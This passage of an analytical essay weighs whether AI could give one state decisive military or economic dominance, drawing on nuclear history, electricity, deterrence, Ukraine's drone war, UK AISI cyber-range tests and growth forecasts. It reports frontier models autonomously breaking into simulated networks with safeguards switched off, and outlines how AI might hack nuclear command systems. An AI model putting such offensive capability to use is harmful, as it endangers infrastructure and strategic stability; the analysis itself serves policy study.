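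Winning battles is also different from winning wars. The side with fewer resources has won about half of all modern wars, but Beckley thinks this is weak evidence about military power. Governments rarely fight when they expect to lose, so in an unusual number of the wars that do happen, the weaker side cares much more about the outcome. North Vietnam and the Taliban outlasted the United States because they were more willing to keep fighting. *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets* (2013), which covers only wars between states, found that wealth and democracy contributed to victory but that relative military capability was the best predictor.

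### The atomic bomb

Biddle leaves nuclear war out of his theory, and Beckley's casualty ratios do not apply to it. Nuclear war is also the area where military power has matched output least closely.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost the United States about $2 billion, less than 1% of the roughly $300 billion it spent on the Second World War. A government with a much smaller economy could have raised that much money over a longer period, but it would have had more trouble finding the industry. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the kind a simple bomb needs, and separating it required enormous plants because it is chemically identical to the rest. Plutonium, the alternative, had to be made in reactors. More than four-fifths of the money went to the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford that did this work, and only about 4% to Los Alamos, where scientists designed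 the bombs. The project employed around 125,000 people at its peak and borrowed about 14,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury for magnet coils because copper was scarce. Britain had excellent physicists and an early start, but it moved its effort to North America because it could not spare the industry during the war.

Productivity therefore helps to explain why the United States got the bomb first, but it explains much less about what happened afterwards. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949 with an economy far smaller than the American one. China followed in 1964, Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, though all three were poor. None of the three could win a long conventional war against the United States, but any of them might do enough damage to make an invasion not worthwhile. Nuclear weapons are much better at preventing an attack than at getting other things a government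 wants. North Korea can use them to deter an invasion, but not to make South Korea accept its rule.

The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years, which is the closest historical case to one country having a decisive technology to itself. It did not use this monopoly to gain control over the Soviet Union, or even to stop Soviet gains. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but supplied the city by air instead of attacking.

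One reason is that the monopoly was weaker than it sounds. In early 1947 the United States probably had only about a dozen bombs, none of them assembled, and its bombers needed bases in other countries to reach most Soviet targets. It had many more bombs by 1949, but that May a military committee under General Hubert Harmon estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40% and would not by themselves make the country surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe. Even if the Soviet Union had surrendered, the Americans would have needed a huge army to occupy it, and they had just sent most of theirs home.

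The Americans also did not know how long their monopoly would last. Shortly before the Soviet test, the CIA thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Some Americans argued for a preventive war, but President Truman was unwilling to start one, and a leader who expects to stay ahead for years has less reason to take such a risk. The American case shows that a technical lead gives control only if its owner can make enough of the weapon, prevent the rival from retaliating by other means, and govern the loser afterwards, and is willing to do all this before the rival catches up. It doesn't show that nobody could have used the monopoly to dominate, because a more ruthless government might have tried.

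American leaders considered giving up their nuclear monopoly. The Baruch Plan, which they presented to the United Nations in 1946, would have given an international body control of uranium and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that attributes the rejection to Soviet suspicion that the plan would make American dominance permanent. Boudreaux and colleagues expect rivals to distrust any plan for AI that does the same for the current leader's advantage.

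### Where the comparison with AI fails

Hatz reviewed 43 works on lessons for AI from nuclear history. The most important difference here is that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses across the economy, so researchers mostly avoid calling competition over AI as a whole an arms race, though they accept that there could be one in military AI. A stock of bombs doesn't raise a car factory's output, but AI could change the balance of power through production and weapons at the same time, which would make the two effects difficult to tell apart.

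Other differences affect whether anyone could control AI the way governments have tried to control nuclear material. Private companies lead AI development, whereas the state took over nuclear research early. AI also changes faster, and there has been no equivalent of Hiroshima to make governments agree about the danger. Some researchers would treat advanced chips as the equivalent of uranium, because both are physical and come from few suppliers, but chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. Someone who steals a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, doesn't have to train the model, whereas the Soviet Union still had to build its own reactors and separation plants after stealing the design of a bomb.

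This last difference suggests that a lead in AI would be shorter than the nuclear one. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz includes, concludes from Soviet spying on Los Alamos that even an equally secure AI project would leak its key ideas about as quickly, and that rivals would stay close behind. Beckley gives a reason to expect longer leads for weapons in general. Germany copied the British battleship *Dreadnought* in three years, but modern forces depend on networks of sensors, satellites and command centres that a less developed country could not easily reproduce, even if it bought or stole parts of them. AI resembles both cases, because a rival could easily copy a model but would find it harder to build an army that uses it well.

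Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite these differences because it offers ideas about deterrence, examples of failed policies, and evidence that governments have taken radical proposals seriously. Her argument is reasonable if the aim is to think of policies, but the comparison is less helpful for prediction because there has been only one nuclear monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe note in another study she reviews that nobody can draw firm conclusions from a single case.

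### How far back the pattern goes

The claim that productivity decides military power is fairly strong for conventional war between states since the middle of the nineteenth century. Beckley's evidence, which covers 1898 to 1987, mostly supports it. The claim is weak for earlier periods, probably because large societies differed much less in productivity. By Bairoch's figures, Britain's manufacturing output per head was only a quarter higher than China's in 1750, but more than thirty times as high by 1900. When the differences were small, horses, discipline, disease or a well-chosen ally could matter more than productivity. The East India Company won control of Bengal after 1757, before Britain had industrialised, partly by persuading the ruler's own commander to change sides. Nuclear weapons have also limited the claim since 1949, because a poor country that has them can deter a rich one.

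Only some of the exceptions resemble what people claim for AI. The Mongols' advantage, unlike AI, came from a whole way of life that their neighbours could not adopt without giving up farming. The conquistadors are closer to Kokotajlo's idea that a small group, or an AI system, could win by outwitting much larger opponents. But governments have been watching AI develop for years, so they are less likely to be taken by surprise than the Incas were.

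Nuclear weapons gave states military power far out of proportion to their economic output, which makes them the best precedent for AI doing the same. If AI does, it will not be the first technology to break the usual link between production and power. But the nuclear precedent gives little support to the idea that whoever leads in AI will dominate. The American nuclear monopoly brought limited political gains and ended after four years, and the lasting effect of nuclear weapons has been to protect weaker states from stronger ones. AI would make its leader dominant only if it helped strong states more than weak ones, and kept doing so after other states had it.

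## Does AI add to military strength gradually, or could it be decisive?

The test of conversion is whether AI could give a state military power out of proportion to its economic output, as nuclear weapons did. Ding and Dafoe expect AI's military effects to be broad, delayed and dependent on industry, which suggests a gradual gain.

### How electricity changed armed forces

Ding and Dafoe base this view mainly on the history of electricity. Inventors built the first practical dynamos, which generate electric current, in the 1860s, and many people expected electricity to produce a superweapon. One journal predicted in 1889 that engines would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield. In 1911 an American magazine imagined a war in 1950 in which guns were obsolete and invisible currents blew up distant ammunition stores. Instead, electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio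 and better control of their guns.

Even electric gun firing and radio took decades to reach full military use. British warships began firing guns electrically in the early 1870s, but by 1914 only about half the battle fleet had director firing, in which a single trigger fires all the guns together. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888. The British fleet had wireless telegraphs by 1900, and navies first used them in war in 1904, but in 1914 the Royal Navy still had only a patchy worldwide network. Air forces were slower still. Aircraft radios worked very badly in the First World War, and Germany did not fully equip its air force with radio until 1938, fifty years after Hertz's demonstration.

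Electricity also helped armed forces indirectly, through the factories that supplied them. In their 2021 preprint, Ding and Dafoe report that electric motors provided under 5% of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and its factories were making 30,000 a year by the end. Cheap electricity made such mass production easier, though wartime spending must explain much of the increase.

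Russia shows what happened to a country without an electrical industry. Its armed forces paid for electrical research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms, but Russia still had to import transformers and measuring instruments, and the war cut off these imports. At Tannenberg in August 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans had access to detailed Russian communications and marching orders, and took about 100,000 prisoners.

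Russia was backward in many ways, so this alone doesn't show that its electrical industry was the problem. Ding and Dafoe therefore compare submarines, which needed a much smaller group of specialists. Russia did well with them. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, some as good as any foreign design, and in 1912 it launched the world's first submarine minelayer. The comparison is sensible, but it covers only two countries and two technologies.

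The submarine case also suggests that a narrow weapon can spread much faster than a general-purpose technology. The first modern submarine entered service in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. Ding and Dafoe count from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s and suggest that AI's full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. Even if they are right, an AI system built for one military task could matter much sooner. Slow change can also have sudden results. Russia lost most of an army in less than a week because of a gap that had opened over decades.

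### Why the inventor may not benefit

The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains the delays differently in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In his account, whether a state adopts a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much the armed forces must reorganise to use it. Rich states can usually pay. Reorganising is harder because it threatens careers and habits, so the inventor often loses its lead to a more flexible rival. Britain, for example, built the first aircraft carriers, but its air force controlled naval aircraft for most of the period between the world wars. By 1941 Japan and the United States had better carrier fleets.

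The US Navy, for example, could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to do so fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority. A captain who used to be out of contact for weeks at a time would now receive orders from people on land.

Horowitz is less sure than Ding and Dafoe that AI will favour states that are already strong. In 2018 he wrote that commercial AI might spread quickly to armed forces around the world and narrow the gap between them, but that the cost of compute could exclude all but the richest countries. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a technology is not the same as adopting it widely, just as owning one dynamo does not electrify an army. Both views could be right if AI models spread quickly but the ability to use them well spreads slowly.

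The argument that the need to reorganise will slow AI's military effects is weakest for uses that require little reorganisation. An army that wants AI to plan its logistics has to change how thousands of people work, but a small intelligence unit that wants to break into foreign computers may need only a good model and enough compute.

### Two kinds of dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of military advantage that AI might give a state. The lower is "subnuclear dominance", in which the state can subdue its adversaries without affecting nuclear deterrence, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, or with much better drones. The higher is a "strategic monopoly", in which the state can also prevent nuclear retaliation, and so can make its rivals do what it wants. It might prevent retaliation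 by locating every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by shooting down whatever its rivals fire.

The argument that AI could be decisive has several steps. One state builds superintelligence before anyone else. It uses the superintelligence to speed up all of its military research, which eventually produces a weapon that rivals can't counter. The state then builds enough of these weapons to matter, and uses or threatens to use them before rivals catch up. Each step could fail even if the earlier ones succeed. The first two concern how good the AI is, but the later ones depend on factories, armed forces and political leaders, which slowed the military use of electricity.

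Subnuclear dominance is also limited, because a state that still has its nuclear weapons can threaten to use them if a cyberattack or a swarm of drones puts its survival at risk. Such dominance would therefore give a leader great power over countries without nuclear weapons, such as Brazil or Indonesia, but much less over Russia or China. To dominate every country, the leader would need the strategic monopoly.

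Pruet and colleagues consider whether military gains from AI would come smoothly or in jumps. If AI improves gradually as a country spends more on it, a small lead gives a small advantage. But some contests have thresholds. Their example is a military trap, a situation in which a move looks good unless the planner thinks far enough ahead. If seeing through a trap requires planning ten decisions ahead, an army whose AI can plan eleven ahead can set one that catches an army whose AI can plan only nine. A small difference in planning ability could then decide an operation. Real wars are full of missing information and bad luck, however, so a few extra steps of planning would probably matter less than in a game with fixed rules.

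### The submarine example

Pruet and colleagues give the most detailed example of how AI could be decisive. They suppose that AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, so that by 2040 the science reaches the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans to keep its Columbia-class submarines in service only until roughly the 2080s, so they would face sensing technology about fifty years more advanced than anything expected during their service.

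This has some technical basis. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Superconducting sensors detect such disturbances extremely well but must be kept very cold, so a superconductor that worked at higher temperatures would make them easier to use at sea. AI is beginning to show promise in the search for such materials, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

The most doubtful assumption is the tenfold speed-up. Sensor research includes building sensors and testing them at sea. If that work takes a fifth of the time now and AI can't speed it up, the whole process would become only five times faster even if the thinking were instant. Experts also disagree widely about AI's effect on science. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. They also quote the computer scientists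 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who think AI might slow science down by helping researchers get good predictions out of bad theories.

The example also assumes that faster science helps the side searching for submarines more than the side hiding them. The same research could produce quieter engines, better hull coatings and more convincing decoys. A navy that knew how to build the sensors would still have to manufacture and maintain a huge number of them, some in waters its rival controls, where the rival could remove or sabotage them. The scenario remains possible, but a tenfold gain in research could easily produce a much smaller gain in the ability to find submarines.

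### Would nuclear deterrence survive?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and former White House official Nikita Lalwani said that deterrence will probably survive advances in AI. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications needed to launch them, or intercept them in flight.

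**Submarines** are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, sound travels through it in complicated ways, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that measure wakes on the surface. But the attacker has to find every submarine at the same moment, because each one could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one, its chance of finding all ten is about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Even at 99% each, it has about a one in ten chance of missing at least one.

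That calculation assumes that finding one submarine doesn't affect the chance of finding the others. But a breakthrough in sensing might expose the whole fleet at once, or a good decoy might hide it. The calculation is also less reassuring for countries with small forces. Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear weapons and usually has only one on patrol, so an attacker would only have to find that one and destroy the rest in port.

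**Mobile missiles** are easier to find than submarines, and AI is already suited to the job. Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks, and the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. AI trained on pictures of the launchers could narrow the area that an attacker would need to search and bomb. The defender can respond cheaply, without AI as good as the attacker's, by putting netting over roads, building decoys and driving the trucks faster.

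AI's effect on **command networks** is more uncertain. An attacker might use AI to hack into the systems that detect an attack and send launch orders. Disabling them could be difficult, since the American network has more than 150 different systems and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Even disabling a network may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the government has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system designed to retaliate automatically. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to affect these networks, and that even a delay could give an attacker time to find submarines and launchers.

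**Missile defence** has to track perhaps hundreds of missiles, tell warheads from decoys and hit the warheads, all within about 30 minutes. AI could help predict the missiles' paths and identify decoys. But decoys usually cost less than interceptors, and an attacker can deliver a nuclear weapon by other routes, such as an underwater drone. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over twenty years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

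An attacker also can't rehearse by testing its malware on a rival's real command network or practising the destruction of every submarine, because the rival might think a war had started. A president would therefore have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons based on an AI system's prediction that the attack would work. This is probably the best argument that deterrence will last, because better technology would only partly make up for the lack of rehearsal.

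Some strategists see value in being able to destroy most of a rival's nuclear weapons, even if some survive. If a rival has 300 warheads and the attacker destroys 90% of them, 30 remain. Many academics think 30 would be enough to deter anyone. American policy has long favoured limiting the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If that view is right, AI could make American threats more believable without making a first strike safe.

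The main exception to Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument is a very fast improvement in AI, which they accept could leave defenders vulnerable for a period. Deterrence lasts if defenders adapt at least as fast as attackers improve. Winter-Levy points out that other countries would see a new missile defence system being built, but might not notice if the United States became much better at interpreting data it already collected. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also thinks that a large enough lead in AI could be dangerous. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* argues that leaders' beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the risks that countries take with AI in nuclear forces.

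Greater wealth from AI would not overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. Winter-Levy notes that the United States and South Korea together already have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output but have little power to coerce it.

### Drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine supports the gradual account better than the decisive one. Pruet and colleagues say that drones and digital operations there have weakened old assumptions about whether large, expensive weapons can survive. With almost no large warships left, Ukraine used missiles and sea drones to drive most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet from its main base in Crimea. This is a case of conversion, since Ukraine got much more military effect from its money than Russia, which has a larger economy.

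But AI was only part of the reason, and often a small part. People still steered most of the drones. Both armies also adapted quickly. When jamming cut the radio link between drone and pilot, both used software that could follow a target on its own, as well as drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable, which needed no AI. Neither army gained a lasting advantage from these methods.

In June 2025 Ukraine hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian airfields and used them to attack bombers, some of which could carry nuclear weapons. Ukraine's security service said AI could take over guiding drones that lost their signal. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which around ten were destroyed. The attack showed that a country without nuclear weapons could damage part of a nuclear force, but it did not come close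 to removing Russia's ability to retaliate, and the war continued.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The strongest evidence for sudden change comes from cyber tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, is a small, weakly defended company network that AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours to attack. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system. Zero Energy is a company network with much stronger security, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in.

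The April results come from The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, the May results from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and the December results from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Complete successes |
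|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | none |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

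AI's ability to break into networks seems to have jumped rather than risen gradually. On Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test that AISI spent five months building, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while two newer models succeeded in every run they finished. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median run as 15.4 hours and $168. At that price, a government's ability to break into networks would depend very little on the size of its economy.

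The simulated network lacked some defences that a well-protected organisation would have. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to notice the attack and respond. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one important Windows security feature was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI considers its results a minimum, because a larger budget or a person guiding the model might improve them.

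Real attacks have so far done much less than they would have to for AI to be decisive. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. Engadget reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after such an attack. OpenAI's models also broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. These incidents show that AI can get into real networks. But to subdue a country, an attacker would have to disable many different systems at once, keep them from recovering, and have some way to exploit the disruption while it lasted.

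Defenders can use the same models. ITPro reports that two British pilot schemes have used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years* describes a larger plan by GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to protect energy, water, health and other essential services with AI agents. Between April and December 2026, the best models went from sometimes breaking into a weak simulated network to reliably breaking into a strong one. If real attacks improve at anything like that pace, five years is a long wait, and the organisational delays that Horowitz describes would hurt defenders more than attackers.

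Even so, the leading state might not keep the advantage. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber tests in 2025, and that the gap had since narrowed. It cautions that this finding doesn't cover the most recent jumps. If the gap stays small, a weaker state could soon attack the leader's networks with similar tools, and the leader probably has more computers to protect.

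These results matter most for Winter-Levy and Lalwani's argument about nuclear command networks, which states probably protect better than almost anything else they own. The Zero Energy range was far simpler than these networks, but the models solved it by experimenting on unfamiliar systems and building their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. This makes it harder to assume that a network is safe because it is unusual or secret. Still, an attacker would not know whether its malware had disabled every route for a launch order until it had started the war.

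## How fast is AI changing what economies can produce?

A government can now buy a cyberattack cheaply, but it still needs a large economy to build ships, support allies and replace what it loses in a long war. The test of pace is about how quickly one economy can outgrow another, which depends on the gap between their growth rates. With a gap of 1 percentage point a year, the ratio of their sizes doubles in about 70 years, compared with about seven years for a gap of 10 points.

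| Growth gap (points a year) | Years for relative size to double | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | |
| 2 | 35 | United States over Britain, GDP, 1870–1913 |
| 3.4 | 20 | Britain over China, manufacturing, 1800–1860 |
| 7 | 10 | China over the United States, GDP, 1980–2010 |
| 10 | 7 | None between large economies over several decades |

The first case uses Angus Maddison's historical GDP estimates, the second the Bairoch figures, and the third official statistics. China's gap was the widest, but China was catching up and could adopt methods already invented elsewhere. A country that already has the best methods has to wait for new ones, and no such country has sustained growth of 10% a year for long. A gap of one or two percentage points caused by AI would therefore be ordinary. AI would clearly pass the test if it let a leading economy outgrow its rivals by 7 points or more.

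Historians call the separation between industrialising countries and the rest the Great Divergence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers considers whether AI will cause a second one. The Council works for the president, and its paper ends by promoting the Trump administration's policies, but its figures are still useful. The Council puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 74%, though the underlying dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the global total. It also reports more than $470 billion of private AI investment in the United States between 2013 and 2024, against roughly $50 billion in the European Union.

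These are leads in what goes into AI, and the Council doesn't estimate how far national output would diverge as a result. AI could also cause a second Great Divergence without changing economies any faster than steam did. Britain's huge lead over China in manufacturing per head took from 1750 to 1900 to build, with Britain's growing an average of only 2.2 percentage points a year faster than China's.

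### What has changed so far

Studies of individual workers have found uneven gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains among beginners. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they thought it had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then. Neither study shows how AI affects a whole country's output, because a support team that answers questions faster adds to output only if it has more questions to answer or its spare staff do other work.

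In the US Census Bureau's survey, the share of firms using AI to produce goods and services rose from under 4% in 2023 to about 10% in September 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports a rise from 18% to 22% over eight months, but these figures come from a later version of the survey question, so they can't be combined with the earlier ones into a single trend. Other measures give much higher figures, including one cited by the Council in which 45% of businesses pay for AI subscriptions.

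Most firms that use AI make only limited use of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* (2026) describes a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025. Only 7% of the firms used AI significantly, while 31% used it moderately, 33% infrequently and 27% not at all.

National statistics show that output per hour in American businesses outside farming has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). But the improvement began too early for generative AI to explain all of it. Jerome Powell, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said in March 2026 that it had started four or five years earlier and that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to show. He suggested that firms might have learned to economise during the labour shortages of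 the pandemic. Annual growth also slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, although firms used more AI in 2025, according to the revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

The 3.6% in the Tribune's headline is one quarter's growth at an annual rate, and such figures are unreliable. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the previous quarter at 1.4%, then revised it to 2.1% three months later. Output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment, so it isn't the same as total factor productivity. Even if AI had caused the whole 0.7-point rise in annual productivity growth since 2019, a country with that extra growth would need about a century to double in size relative to one without it.

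### Building AI and using it

Spending on a data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later uses it to produce more. Productivity gains come from using AI, and a country can get them from data centres abroad. People often confuse the spending with the productivity gains when they say that AI is driving American growth.

Even the effect of the spending is hard to measure. The Council of Economic Advisers estimates that AI investment added 1.3% to GDP, at an annual rate, in the first half of 2025. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports two estimates of AI's share of American growth that year, 92% and 39%, while economists at Goldman Sachs put its contribution at "basically zero". The estimates differ mainly in how they treat imports. About three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre is computing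 equipment, much of it made in Asia. If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $60 goes on imported chips, the project adds only $40 to American GDP.

An imported chip neither raises nor lowers measured growth, because statisticians count it as investment and then subtract it as an import. Some economists say these imports drag growth down, but that misreads the accounts. Capital Economics estimates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular* (2026). That seems more plausible than either extreme.

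The boom also has a precedent. AI-related capital spending has risen by about 1.2% of GDP since early 2020, compared with 1.5% over the same length of time in the internet boom of the 1990s, according to Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth*. During that earlier boom, annual growth in total factor productivity rose by about 0.6 percentage points, which was welcome but did not transform America's position in the world.

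### From almost nothing to 45% a year

The best-known low forecast comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated in 2024 that within ten years AI would profitably take over or assist with about 4.6% of the economy's tasks and cut their cost by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a gain in total factor productivity of about 0.66% over the decade. The calculation is sound if the inputs are right, but he based them on early chatbots, and the share of tasks now looks much too low. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel reworked it the same year with different inputs and got about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's annual rate.

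The Council of Economic Advisers thinks AI investment in 2025 already seems to rule out the lowest forecasts. This argument is weak because it uses spending on building AI to refute estimates of the gains from using it. The Council's list of forecasts includes Goldman Sachs's estimate that AI would make world GDP 7% higher after ten years, and a range of 20% to 45% for the United States from Aldasoro and colleagues. The highest forecast comes from a 2001 model by Robin Hanson, in which machines can do every human task and the economy grows by 45% a year. The Council mentions this result but leaves AGI out of its analysis.

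The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, from October 2025 to February 2026 for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median economist expected American growth of 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in a typical official or private forecast. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030, in which robots can do nearly all industrial tasks and AI can run a business as well as a competent chief executive. Even in that scenario, their median growth forecast was only 3.5%, though they were very unsure, with an 80% range for 2050 of 1% to 7%.

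*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates future growth from the history of automation in the United States. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, growth reaches just 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, the simulation has growth reaching 13% by 2040, according to an investor who blogs as Bayesian Investor (*Weak links and limits to economic growth*, 2026). He himself expects at least 30% by then.

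| Forecast | Effect of AI | Extra growth (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US GDP 0.9–1.6% higher after ten years | 0.1–0.2 |
| Goldman Sachs | World GDP 7% higher after ten years | 0.7 |
| Median economist, Forecasting Research Institute | 2.5% growth, or 3.5% with rapid AI progress | 0.5 or 1.5 |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | US GDP 20–45% higher after ten years | 1.8–3.8 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest case | 13% growth by 2040 | 11 |
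| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% growth by 2040 | 28 |
| Hanson | 45% growth | 43 |

The last column shows how fast a country using AI would pull away from one that gained nothing from it, assuming growth of about 2% without AI. If both countries use AI, the gap is smaller, and it could be zero even at 30% growth. On the lower forecasts, AI would shift power more slowly than industrialisation did. Only the last three forecasts would clearly pass the test of pace, and only if some large countries missed out on the gains from AI.

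### How growth could become explosive

In the formula Y = A × F(K, L), adding machines (K) without adding workers (L) brings smaller and smaller gains, because there are too few people to run them. Population grows slowly, so in the long run growth depends on better methods, which raise A. An AI system that can do a person's work would remove the limit set by the number of workers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses the term "artificial labour" for machines that do people's work but can be accumulated by their owners like other capital.

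If machines can do all the work, L drops out, and the simplest version of the formula is

Y = A × K

Here K includes the machines that have replaced workers. If owners reinvest a share s of output each year, and a share d of the capital wears out, the economy grows at the rate

g = s × A − d

Suppose that $3 of capital produces $1 of output a year, that owners reinvest a quarter of output, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. Growth is then 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3.3% a year. To reach 30% with the same rates of reinvestment and wear, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.40 a year. Replacing workers is therefore not enough to make growth explosive. The machines must also be very productive, or their owners must reinvest much more of what they earn.

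Growth becomes explosive if A rises as the economy grows. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) includes a model in which production generates data, the data let firms automate more tasks, and automation raises output. Neither data nor capital can make output grow without limit alone, but they can together. The general condition is that A rises with some power of output, however small:

A = Y^ω, with ω greater than zero

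If ω is 0.2 and capital doesn't wear out, each doubling of capital takes about 16% less time than the one before. If the first takes ten years, the second takes 8.4 and the third 7.1. At that rate, infinitely many doublings fit into about 63 years. No real economy can become infinite, so something outside the model has to stop the process first.

AI might raise A in several ways at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a feedback loop in which better AI raises output and the added output pays for more compute, which improves AI further. AI can also help find better algorithms. The same model can describe a single AI company, with its revenue in place of GDP. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse focus on research. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while total AI thinking is growing more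 than 500 times faster than human thinking. They expect a century's worth of technological progress in under ten years once AI does as much research as people do, with smaller gains in drug development and high-energy physics, where experiments are slow or expensive.

### What could hold growth back

Jones and Tonetti think the main limit is that tasks depend on each other, so the slowest ones hold back the rest. They call these slow tasks weak links. Suppose an economy's work falls into two equal halves that produce Y₁ and Y₂, both starting at 1, and that total output is

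Y = 1 / (0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂)

If AI makes Y₁, the output of half the tasks, infinite, total output only doubles. If the workers this frees move to the other half and double what it produces, total output doubles again, to four times its original level. If AI instead does 90% of the work without limit, total output rises tenfold even if no workers change jobs, and at 99% it rises a hundredfold. Most of the gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks. For this reason, Jones (2026) expects the large benefits to be delayed, even though he calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*.

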